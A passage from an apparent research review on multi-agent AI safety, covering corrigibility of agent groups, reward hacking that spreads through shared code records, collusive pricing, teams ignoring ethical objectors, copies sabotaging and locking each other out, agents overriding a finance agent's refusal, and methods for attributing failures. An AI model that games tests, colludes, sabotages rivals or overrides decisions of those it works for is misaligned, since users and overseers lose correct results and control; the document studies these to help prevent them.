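This cannot happen if the two campaigns' values add up, so that running both is worth $u_1 + u_2$. Suppose the second campaign is already running. The manager then chooses between $u_2$ without the first campaign and $u_1 + u_2$ with it. The difference is $u_1$, just as if the first campaign were the only one, so the first agent has the same reason to wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that with additive values, a group of any size is corrigible if and only if each member is.

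In other cases, what counts is how much an agent's action adds once the other has acted. If $f(u_1, u_2)$ is the value of running both campaigns, the first agent's contribution is

$$z = f(u_1, u_2) - u_2$$

When the second agent launches, the first prefers to wait exactly when $z$ passes the one-agent test. With the split budget, $z = 0.4u_1 - 0.4u_2$. Its mean is $0.4 \times 0.48 + 0.4 \times 0.48 = 0.384$ and its variance is $0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32$, so the limit is 0.16. The agent's expected gain has fallen only from 0.48 to 0.384, while the variance that gave it a reason to ask has fallen from 1 to 0.32. The mean is now over the limit, so the agent launches.

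Campaigns that reinforce each other can cause the same problem. If running both adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign will reason as though it expected 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5.

### How much the example owes to its numbers

The example is an extreme case, since a lone agent prefers waiting to launching by only 0.49 to 0.48, but the result doesn't depend entirely on that small gap. Suppose each agent expects $\mu$ from its own campaign and $-\mu$ from the other's. By the same test, the first agent responds to a launch by launching when $\mu$ is above 0.2, and the second does so when it is above 0.3, so both launching is an equilibrium for any $\mu$ above 0.3. At $\mu = 0.35$, a lone agent would value waiting at about 0.40 and launching at 0.35, so it would clearly prefer to wait and ask.

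The stronger claim, that the only pure equilibrium is for both agents to launch, requires beliefs close to the limit. For some milder beliefs, Agrawal and colleagues find that it is also an equilibrium for both to wait. The agents might then ask or not, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The example depends even more on the manager being very unreliable. With $\beta = 1$, the manager approves 27 per cent of campaigns that would lose 1 and rejects 27 per cent of those that would earn 1. At $\beta = 0.4$ the error rate drops to 8 per cent, and each agent would prefer to wait even if the other launched. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting could never leave an agent worse off, because it would only give the manager more options.

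The model also assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, and know each other's beliefs without revising their own. A sensible agent might become less sure of its campaign after learning that a colleague with the same goal expects the campaign to lose money. The paper contains no tests with language models. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), by Edmund Dable-Heath and colleagues, found that uncertainty can keep several agents corrigible in particular cases, which is compatible with the new result.

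Agrawal and colleagues describe the additive case as a knife-edge and report that incorrigible groups also appeared under many other ways of combining values, including taking the larger or smaller of the two. "Knife-edge" is somewhat too strong for any particular pair of agents. An agent that expects 0.4 can receive a bonus of up to 0.1 before it stops asking, so a designer gets some protection by keeping the agents' work nearly independent.

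### A flooded queue and matching prices

Language models have produced similar results in experiments. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

An agent might do this because it would get fewer answers if it alone cut back. Suppose that ten agents share a system that can answer 100 requests a second and picks which ones to answer at random. If each agent sends 30 a second, two thirds of the requests go unanswered, but every agent still gets a tenth of the answers. If one agent cuts back to one request a second while the others carry on, it gets 1 of every 271 answers. Frequent requests would do no harm if an agent had the system to itself, so a test of one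 agent might well miss the problem.

Anthropic gives these totals for a single run and does not say how many jobs the system could have accepted, so it is unclear how much harm the flood of jobs did. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though whether they would follow them depends on their prompts and the model.

The agents were also very similar, which makes such pile-ups more likely. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others, but everyone loses if all do it. Agents that could communicate while playing this game settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time.

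In a pricing game, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Such an agreement between human competitors would be illegal in many countries, so these agents did not behave well by ordinary standards.

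The version without a private channel is a better test of whether well-behaved agents can produce a bad result together. The agents could see one another's prices only on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion, but textbook competition between sellers with the same product and the same costs also leads to identical prices, at a level just above cost. Collusion would mean higher prices, and Anthropic does not report how high prices were in these runs. If they were high, each agent did what its owner wanted and only the buyers lost, so whether the result was bad depends on whose interests the system is supposed to serve.

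*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour. Several kinds of agent groups showed collusion-like coordination and conformity, and existing safeguards on the individual agents did not prevent either.

### Would a good agent have checked?

One could object that few of these agents behaved well, because a good service agent would have checked the total before paying. The compensation experiment partly supports this. In 33 of the 48 runs that went over the cap, the agent whose payment crossed it already had the earlier total in its history. Only 6 of the 48 agents had searched the company's policies, and one mentioned the cap. A more diligent agent would have checked both the total and the policies. The GPT-5.6 models did better, which suggests that some of the problem will shrink as models improve.

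Ma and colleagues still count these as interaction failures because the harm came from payments by several agents, whether or not any agent knew the total. They are right about where the harm came from, but the critic is asking whether each agent acted acceptably. The billing agent that saw $40 and paid another $10 is a weak example of good behaviour. It is a better one if the agent had no reason to suspect a cap, so the judgement again depends on how much an observer should expect of each agent.

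Checking the total would not always be enough, either. Suppose a customer has received $20 and two agents handle requests at once. Each looks up the total, finds that another $20 would bring it exactly to the $40 cap, and pays. The customer now has $60, although both agents had the rule and checked. This could not happen in the simulation, which handled tickets one at a time, but a busy company would face it. To prevent it, the system must treat the check and the payment as one step.

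The other cases require different knowledge. To choose a considerate request rate, an agent in the job queue would have to know how many others were using the queue and how much the system could handle. The pricing agents would have to know whether their shared price was harming buyers, and would need some reason to care about that more than profit. The advertising agents already know everything relevant about each other. Learning more about each other's intentions would only confirm that launching is the best reply, so extra checking would not help unless it changed their beliefs.

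*Aligning AI Teams (2026)* studied teams of individually aligned agents that made different safety-related choices from the same model working alone. It points out that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, because agents that take initiative beyond their scope can also cause harm. For example, a billing agent that audits other agents' payments before every decision has started to do the finance agent's job.

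### What a fuller specification can fix

Developers could also write better rules, most simply by replacing a rule that doesn't compose with one that does. If each of the five service agents could pay at most $8, the total could never exceed $40, whatever the agents knew. But under the rules of the simulation, $8 would never be enough to raise a customer's satisfaction score, so a customer with one serious complaint would get too little even if no other agent had paid anything.

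A simpler fix for the advertising example is to require the manager's approval for every launch. If neither agent can launch without approval, the group can't either. The agents' calculations then no longer decide whether a campaign launches, and the developer can enforce the rule by giving only the manager the ability to launch. The drawback is that the firm has to accept the mistakes of a manager who approves many bad campaigns, which the agents were trying to avoid.

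A limit on each agent's requests reliably prevents the job queue from being overloaded only while the number of agents stays fixed. If the system can answer 100 requests a second, ten agents can each send 10, but adding ten more agents under the same limit allows a total of 200. Either the limits must change whenever the number of agents does, or the queue itself must ration requests.

A shared check avoids much of this, and the repair to the compensation system added one. But the repair also shifted some of the problems elsewhere. When Ma and colleagues audited the 20 repaired runs, they found five cases of related risks that the new rule didn't cover. In the recurring pattern, the system blocked one agent's payment, the finance agent rejected the request, and another agent then paid it on its own authority. The total stayed under $40, so the new check allowed the payment even though it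 overrode the finance agent's decision. A further rule could prevent this, but only if someone had foreseen the problem.

*Aligning AI Teams* tested a more general remedy. A coordinating agent wrote a specification of the safety goals for the whole system, and one team member became the safety lead, responsible for meeting them. This combination most reliably made the team behave like a single agent again. The study uses the single agent as its target because that agent has all the information, so the remedy can make a team only about as safe as the model was alone. The remedy also relies on the coordinating agent to foresee which goals the members might jointly miss.

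Developers can't count on foreseeing every bad result that agents might produce together. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent will run something equivalent to a given dangerous program. Limits on memory and running time make the question decidable, but answering it is still intractable. This rules out a general way to certify that a group of agents is safe, but developers can still enforce narrow rules. A payment system that controls the only way for money to leave the company can enforce a $40 cap without predicting what any agent will do. Where there is no such control point, as with whether the analyst and writer mean the same thing by "2025", the developer has to test the agents together.

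## Do agents behave worse in company than alone?

Some agents behave worse in company than alone, and how much worse depends on the model and on what the other agents show it. The service agents that overspent are not an example, because each could have had the same habits alone. By contrast, suppose the Ardley checker always opens the filing when it works alone, but approves a draft unread once it has seen two other checkers approve it. Testing the checker alone would then give misleading results about both the checker and the pipeline.

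Role drift is one such change. To find out whether agents also break rules more often in company, researchers have to run the same model on the same task alone and with other agents. They have done this most thoroughly with programming problems.

### A test that honest code cannot pass

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the rules. Passing this way is reward hacking, or earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

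Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Because one test was wrong, the program accepted the cheats and rejected the correct solutions.

Agents on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated more in teams than alone because the team instructions contained an extra sentence, which told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. When Vaid gave the extra sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated. In a later experiment with teams of 7 and 256, 2 of 314 agents with an empty record cheated, so belonging to a team made no visible difference.

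Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record held only honest work. This comparison is hard to interpret because it appears to come from teams of live agents. A problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its teammates to cheat as well, so cheats would cluster even if no agent copied another.

### What makes the evidence causal

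To rule this out, Vaid planted each agent's record, usually changing one feature at a time, and gave agents in every condition the same problems. A program flagged possible cheats, and language models that did not know the condition then read the flagged code. Vaid fixed the sample sizes, predictions and analysis before each of the 17 experiments. The table shows how often agents cheated as Vaid added accepted cheats to the record.

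| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These are better estimates of the effect than the comparison of 94 with 4 per cent. Seeing one accepted cheat roughly doubled Luna's already high cheating rate and raised GPT-4.1's more than ninefold. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

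All 84 agents copied the cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same code when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Most of the effect would therefore occur in a lone agent that found an accepted cheat in its own history. Other agents matter mainly because they supply cheats that a lone agent would seldom produce.

An agent might copy an accepted cheat because the label suggests that the system permits it, or because the code shows a way to pass. The experiments support both explanations. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the same code came with an added line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance. But rejected cheats can also show agents how to pass. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

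The change lasted only while the agent kept its history. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

This evidence covers only one kind of task with one kind of flaw, and most of the 20,111 agents ran on Luna. Vaid also owns part of a start-up that simulates companies staffed by agents, though the preregistered design leaves less room to interpret the data selectively.

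### Cheating in a network

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over four rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent.

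This is weaker evidence than the planted records, because every network contained a planted cheater and Vaid could not choose which other agents had a cheating neighbour. Only six of the 191 live agents in a network saw the planted cheater's code directly. Most of the agents that cheated in the first of those rounds probably worked out the cheat for themselves. Watching honest teammates fail may have prompted them, since in a separate experiment six failing teammates raised cheating from 0 to 14 per cent. Cheating also does not seem to spread at all on some problems. All 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem, a third of the experiment's total, followed the rule.

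Vaid controlled which networks contained warnings. Where the planted honest agents announced that the test was faulty, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, instead of 30 per cent. In small teams with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had labelled the cheat as accepted. After the same warning, 82 per cent of agents still cheated, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which gives warnings time to arrive before a cheat is accepted.

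### When a cheat grows and when it fades

Models differ in how readily they copy a cheat, and their order changes between studies. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open-weight models until they learned to interfere with the software that runs the tests, then showed their code to other models as a teammate's work. Cheating spread more from one of two such models. After seeing ten examples from it, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 per cent of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied the cheat and the one Claude model did not. The two studies used different model versions and different cheats, so neither supports a general ranking of the companies' models.

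GPT-5.5's low figure also applies only to first attempts. When its code failed and it could try again after seeing the test results, it cheated in 25 per cent of those cases, which an evaluation limited to one attempt would not have detected.

Hu and colleagues also work out when a rare cheat becomes more common as agents learn from one another's code. Each agent sees $k$ programs that passed the tests, of which a small share $x$ are cheats. The chance that one of the $k$ is a cheat is then about $kx$. Let $\theta$ be the chance that an agent that sees one cheat produces a successful cheat itself, and $u$ the chance that an agent that sees none solves the problem honestly. The share of cheats among the next agents' passing programs is about $kx\theta/u$, so each step multiplies it by

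$$R = \frac{k\theta}{u}$$

Cheating grows if $R$ is above 1 and fades if it is below. With $k = 5$ and $\theta = 0.1$, $R$ is 1.25 on a hard problem that agents solve honestly 40 per cent of the time. It falls to 0.625 on an easier problem that they solve honestly 80 per cent of the time, because honest solutions crowd out the cheats. Cheating could therefore spread on the harder problem and fade on the easier one, even if agents are equally tempted to cheat on both.

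The formula keeps $\theta$ fixed, but agents can make a cheat more attractive as they pass it on. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard problems, comments that justified the cheat became more frequent and more persuasive, and cheating increased after the original source had left.

Review by separate verifiers blocked most cheats, but even the strictest rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers also let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the tests, so passing tests can evidently mislead the checker as well as the programmer.

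### Why harmful ideas are easier to stop

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to adopt them and pass them on, a kind of bad influence they found developers can limit fairly easily. They used a language model to rewrite each idea over many generations until it spread well, then had one agent with the idea join five others on a coding project. A harmless devotion to whales spread among agents on Claude Haiku 4.5. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not on Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

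In a second setting, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely, even against ideas that the researchers had tried to adapt to the warning. Agents with a task were also less likely to pass an idea on, mostly because the task distracted them. The same methods did not produce an idea that spread well on a simulated social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

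Vaid's agents also had a standing instruction, a plain rule against cheating, but it failed to protect most of them. A likely reason is that an ideology distracts an agent from its task, while a cheat helps the agent finish it. It may also matter that the warning in *Mind Viruses* described how the influence works, whereas Vaid's rule did not say that accepted work might break it. When Vaid added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent on GPT-4.1 but only from 95 to 81 per cent on Luna. Explaining the problem therefore helped, but less reliably than the warning against ideologies did.

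### Teams that ignore their objectors

Bad behaviour can also appear in a group that contains no cheater. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model across 12 tasks. In ten of them, a consultancy had to advise a client whose business goal could encourage misconduct. In one of these, based on a real case of discriminatory lending, the client was a regional bank that wanted to raise its profits. In the other two tasks, a software team had to build a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

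With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics. The ethics score measured how well the advice followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude, on a scale from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Some of that gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals counted as ethical. Among proposals that engaged with the request, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

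Part of the cause was how the teams divided the work. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents that only had to search the web or project revenue contributed without considering the purpose. When some agents objected, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. A team can therefore be less likely than a lone agent to refuse a doubtful request, even if no agent becomes less ethical. If each agent independently refuses half the time, ten agents that work around any refuser stop only when all ten refuse, about once in a thousand requests.

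In other cases, agents seem to behave differently in company. While building the news recommender, one agent devised an approach that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent approved it without comment, even though it had written a more balanced method itself. Shen and colleagues suggest that the presence of a reviewer may lead each agent to assume that another is responsible for ethics.

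A newer model narrowed the ethical gap between teams and single agents on some tasks but not all. On scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the gap fell from 0.48 with Opus 4.1 to 0.05 with Opus 4.5 for the consultancy teams, and from 0.15 to 0.01 for the sepsis teams. On the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. The researchers found no comparable gap with OpenAI's models, but this is weak reassurance because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even alone and GPT-5 mini's teams had trouble sending emails in the right format.

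### Three copies with incompatible instructions

Agents can also come into conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran 120 episodes per model, each up to four hours long, and sorted them by how the conflict ended. A conflict could end by force (one agent locked the others out), passivity (all but one gave up), or truce (all three agreed on a resolution). Some conflicts were never resolved.

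With every model, agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unresolved. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, often with the agents apologising, undoing the damage and asking for a person to intervene.

The 98 per cent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it records only the final state. In some episodes one agent first won by force and later gave way. In several episodes the agents reached a truce by holding a contest between the three languages, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions without giving those users a say. One agent in such a contest looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its language.

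Anthropic did not need to test a lone agent for comparison, since an agent with no rival has nobody to sabotage. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether conflict changed the agents' habits or only exposed an existing tendency to finish the job by any means. The distinction matters little to a developer, because an ordinary test of one agent would have missed the problem either way.

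According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked separately in a 2026 security evaluation took on goals from one another and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Here too, it is unclear whether contact made the agents behave worse, because Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, thinks they were probably already misbehaving when they met.

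### What tests of single agents can predict

A test of a lone agent can estimate how often bad behaviour starts. If 7 per cent of lone agents cheat, a team of 16 should begin with about one cheater. If the agents decide independently, the chance that at least one of them cheats is

$$1 - 0.93^{16} \approx 0.69$$

Copies of one model tend to act alike, so the true chance is probably lower. But if one agent cheats and the system accepts its code into the shared record, nearly all the others may cheat in the next round. Testing an agent alone doesn't measure that second step, and it doesn't rank models correctly either. GPT-4.1 cheated less often than GPT-5.6 Terra when the record held no cheat, but more often once it held one.

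A developer can measure the second step without running a team. Vaid uses planted records and scripted teammates to test one agent at a time, and the same method could show whether a reviewer defers to a bad plan. But scripted teammates cannot retaliate, negotiate or improve a cheat as they pass it on. To observe those behaviors, a developer has to run the whole team, preferably for several rounds.

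In August 2026, system cards, the documents in which developers publish their test results for a model, contained few tests of agents in groups. Anderson found only some basic tests of what groups can do, in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. This omits a test in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports that a team scored 86.57 per cent on the web-search test BrowseComp and a single agent scored 83.73. But BrowseComp also measures ability, and a team could score well on it while its members copied cheats or ignored objections.

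In Vending Bench Arena, Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this partly to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. The company left that training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

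## Which agent caused the failure, and who answers for it?

A failure can result from one agent's mistake, several mistakes, or no mistake by any agent. The best automated methods now find the responsible step in about half of short traces and under a third of long ones. Whatever they find, an agent can't pay compensation or lose its job, so a person or an organisation has to answer for the result.

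### The earliest step that would have saved the run

Failure attribution means identifying the agent, step or other cause responsible for a failed run. Most later studies use the definition from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which depends on what would have happened if one step had been different.

Let $\tau$ be the trace of a run in which one agent acts at each step, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$. Replace that action with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and let the later steps follow from the change. If the new trace is $\tau^{(i,t)}$, the mistake is decisive when

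$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

Zhang and colleagues define a run's decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

In the second Ardley run, correcting either the searcher's swapped digits or the checker's shallow check would have prevented the failure. Choosing the earliest mistake gives a single decisive error, the searcher's. But the developer might gain more by fixing the checker, which could also catch other agents' mistakes in later reports.

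The definition is also somewhat unclear about what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means every later step becomes correct, fixing the first mistake in a run will always make the run succeed, and even a harmless misspelling can be the decisive error. If later agents instead respond to the correction as they normally would, harmless mistakes no longer count as decisive, but some failed runs have no decisive error. The second reading is more useful for debugging because it identifies mistakes that affected the outcome.

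### From 14 per cent to 55 per cent

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 systems. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled a team of agents for the task, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, the general-purpose assistant that also appears in MAST, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the decisive errors, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled these by discussion.

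The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the decisive error in three ways. In the first, it read the whole trace at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw. In the third, it did a binary search, repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining trace contained the error until one step was left.

Averaged over all the tests, reading the whole trace was the best way to identify the responsible agent, with 53.5 per cent accuracy. Reading step by step was the best way to identify the exact step, but it was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole conversation to compare agents but loses track of individual steps in a long text. On the longest traces, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

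The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the same benchmark in 2025 and 2026. The GPT-4o figures are from tests in which the model did not have access to the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole trace | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
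| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o, binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, step by step | 54.4 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 25.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, influence graph | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

On short traces, GPT-4o was worse than random guessing at finding the decisive step. Claude Opus 5 did far better with the same step-by-step approach. The last row comes from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which represents the trace as a graph of influences. The graph added 13 points on short traces but found only two more of the 58 decisive steps in long ones. An earlier graph method, from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), found just as many steps in the long traces and named the agent more accurately, at 72.4 per cent.

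The influence graph scored between 53 and 55 per cent on short traces with each of four models, so a stronger model seems to add little once the graph is used. Doubtful labels may be part of the reason, since the experts were often unsure of them.

Some methods may also exploit where the labelled mistakes tend to occur. If most mistakes in a benchmark came in the second step, a program that always answered "step two" would score well without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures how much better a method does than a baseline that uses only position.

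*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on labelled traces and uses each step's position when scoring it. The network takes 0.61 seconds for a short trace, compared with 2.92 for the fastest method that prompts a language model. It was also more accurate than the best alternative tested, by 4.8 points on short traces and 10.4 points on long ones. Some of that gain may come from using position to learn where this benchmark's mistakes usually fall.

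Newer benchmarks are larger but also have problems. Before testing on one called Who&When Pro, *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data that revealed where the benchmark's makers had planted errors. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) used 1,750 multi-agent runs from the same benchmark and left out the single-agent runs, on which methods already score close to the maximum. It also kept only runs with a single error, which excludes some of the hardest cases.

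### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

A model that reads a trace to find the cause of a failure can pick the most conspicuous problem instead. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a Magentic-One run in which the agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a student paper. They searched the web with a poor description, later made another poor search, and gave up without an answer. A model that read the trace identified an unrelated step as the cause because it contained the words "Error" and "file not found".

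Ge and colleagues' method, FAMAS, runs the task several more times and compares the traces. A language model lists who did what in each run and with what result, then groups actions that differ only in wording. FAMAS gives each action a score based on how often it recurs. This is called spectrum analysis, and programmers use it to find faulty lines of code. A standard formula for the score is

$$\frac{f}{\sqrt{F\,(f+s)}}$$

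where $F$ is the number of failed runs, and $f$ and $s$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain the action.

The fish-bag task was run five times, and three runs failed. Suppose the poor search appeared in all three failures and in neither success. Its score is $3/\sqrt{3 \times 3}$, or 1. An action that appeared in all five runs scores $3/\sqrt{3 \times 5}$, or 0.77. The file error appeared only in the original run, so it scores $1/\sqrt{3 \times 1}$, or 0.58, and no longer looks like the most likely cause. Plain counts like these tend to give busy agents higher scores, so Ge and colleagues adjust the formula for how often each agent acts.

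FAMAS found the decisive action in 29.35 per cent of the Who&When runs, a good result for 2025. It needs several complete reruns, and repeating a task can be unsafe if the agents send emails or spend money. It also assumes that the responsible action recurs, but the Ardley searcher might swap two digits only once in a hundred runs. If every rerun succeeds, any action found only in the failed run scores 1 under the standard formula, including harmless ones. The clashing instructions in the third Ardley run make every rerun fail, so every action common to all the runs scores 1. The method works best when a task fails only some of the time, and for the same reason each time.

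### Tracing dependencies without rerunning

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead has language models reason about causes. A model first lists every step that looks wrong, without deciding which ones mattered. It then draws an arrow from one step to a later one if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model uses this graph, the full trace and the correct answer to the task to name a provisional culprit.

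A smaller model then examines the steps connected to that culprit. It writes a corrected version of the trace and predicts the final answer if only the first $i$ steps were corrected. The contribution of step $i$ is

$$\Delta S_i = S_i - S_{i-1}$$

where $S_i$ is how closely the predicted answer resembles the correct one. The method follows the arrows forwards and backwards from the provisional culprit, moving each time to the neighbour with the largest positive contribution. When no neighbour improves the answer, it chooses the decisive error from the steps it has collected.

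In one trace, agents had to find a missing character in a program and answered "k" instead of a backtick. A web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution at step 12. The first stage of attribution identified step 9 as the cause. The second stage chose step 12 instead, because correcting it improved the predicted answer most.

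DCFA found the right step in 44.8 per cent of short traces and 20.7 per cent of long ones, averaged over six models. It takes about 300 seconds and 32,000 tokens per trace, compared with 15 seconds and 6,000 tokens for a single reading. Dropping the second stage cuts the time to 32 seconds and lowers overall accuracy only from 32.7 to 30.1 per cent, so most developers could probably do without it.

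DCFA needs the correct answer. A developer testing on known problems has it, but a client reading a new report on Ardley doesn't. The model also only predicts the effect of each correction. DCFA's similarity measure may be a poor guide when answers differ by a single digit or a minus sign.

### Changing a step and running again

*DoVer* (2025) tests guesses about which step caused a failure by experiment. The method divides a trace into separate attempts at the task, proposes a faulty step, changes it and resumes the run from that point. If the run then succeeds, the guess gains support.

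This requires the system to save its state so that a run can restart in the middle. Adding this ability to existing systems took considerable engineering effort. Part of the evaluation relied on language models to judge whether the agents had carried out a change and made progress. The tests covered only web research and maths problems.

A successful rerun can also be luck, because agents don't act the same way every time. In the fish-bag task, two of four reruns succeeded without any change. If that reflects the system's usual success rate, a useless correction would appear to work half the time. A developer therefore has to run the task several times both with and without the change, which multiplies the compute needed. Someone who only wants to improve a pipeline can instead look for the agent whose repair helps most on average, as with REPA, without deciding which agent caused a given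 run to fail.

### Two errors that each spoil the report

The definition of a decisive error does not work when either of two mistakes alone would cause the failure. Suppose the Ardley pipeline has no checker. The searcher writes the 2025 revenue as 428 instead of 482, and the analyst separately misreads the previous year's 440 as 490. The true growth rate is +9.5 per cent.

| Mistake corrected | Growth in the report | Distance from the truth |
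|---|---|---|
| Neither | −12.7% | 22.2 points |
| The searcher's only | −1.6% | 11.2 points |
| The analyst's only | −2.7% | 12.3 points |
| Both | +9.5% | 0 |

Correcting only one of the mistakes still leaves the client reading that a growing company is shrinking. Neither mistake is therefore a decisive error, and the run has none, even though both agents made mistakes. Adding a careless checker makes the checker's lapse the only decisive error, because a careful checker would have caught both mistakes, and the two agents that got the figures wrong escape blame.

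Wang and colleagues deal with this by choosing the step whose correction brings the "largest reduction" in the failure. Correcting the searcher removes 11.0 points of error and correcting the analyst removes 9.9, so the searcher gets the blame. The margin is small and depends on the measure. If the client only wants to know whether Ardley grew, neither correction improves the answer, and the rule doesn't identify which agent to blame. Naming one agent also hides that the developer has to fix both.

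Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide the outcome among all the actions instead. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a reward among players who earned it together. If $\Omega$ is the set of all $n$ actions, the score of action $a$ is

$$\phi(a) = \sum_{S \subseteq \Omega \setminus \{a\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

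Here $v(S)$ is the harm that results when the actions in $S$ happen as they did and safe alternatives replace the rest. The formula gives the average harm that $a$ adds across all orders in which the actions could be introduced.

Two mistakes can be added in two orders. If any wrong report counts as 1, the first mistake adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a score of one half. Measured in points of growth, the searcher's score is 11.6 and the analyst's is 10.6, which add up to the full 22.2.

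These scores divide the blame sensibly but don't show which repair would work. The two mistakes in the second Ardley run also get one half each, but correcting one of them would have been enough to save the report, whereas two corrections are needed here.

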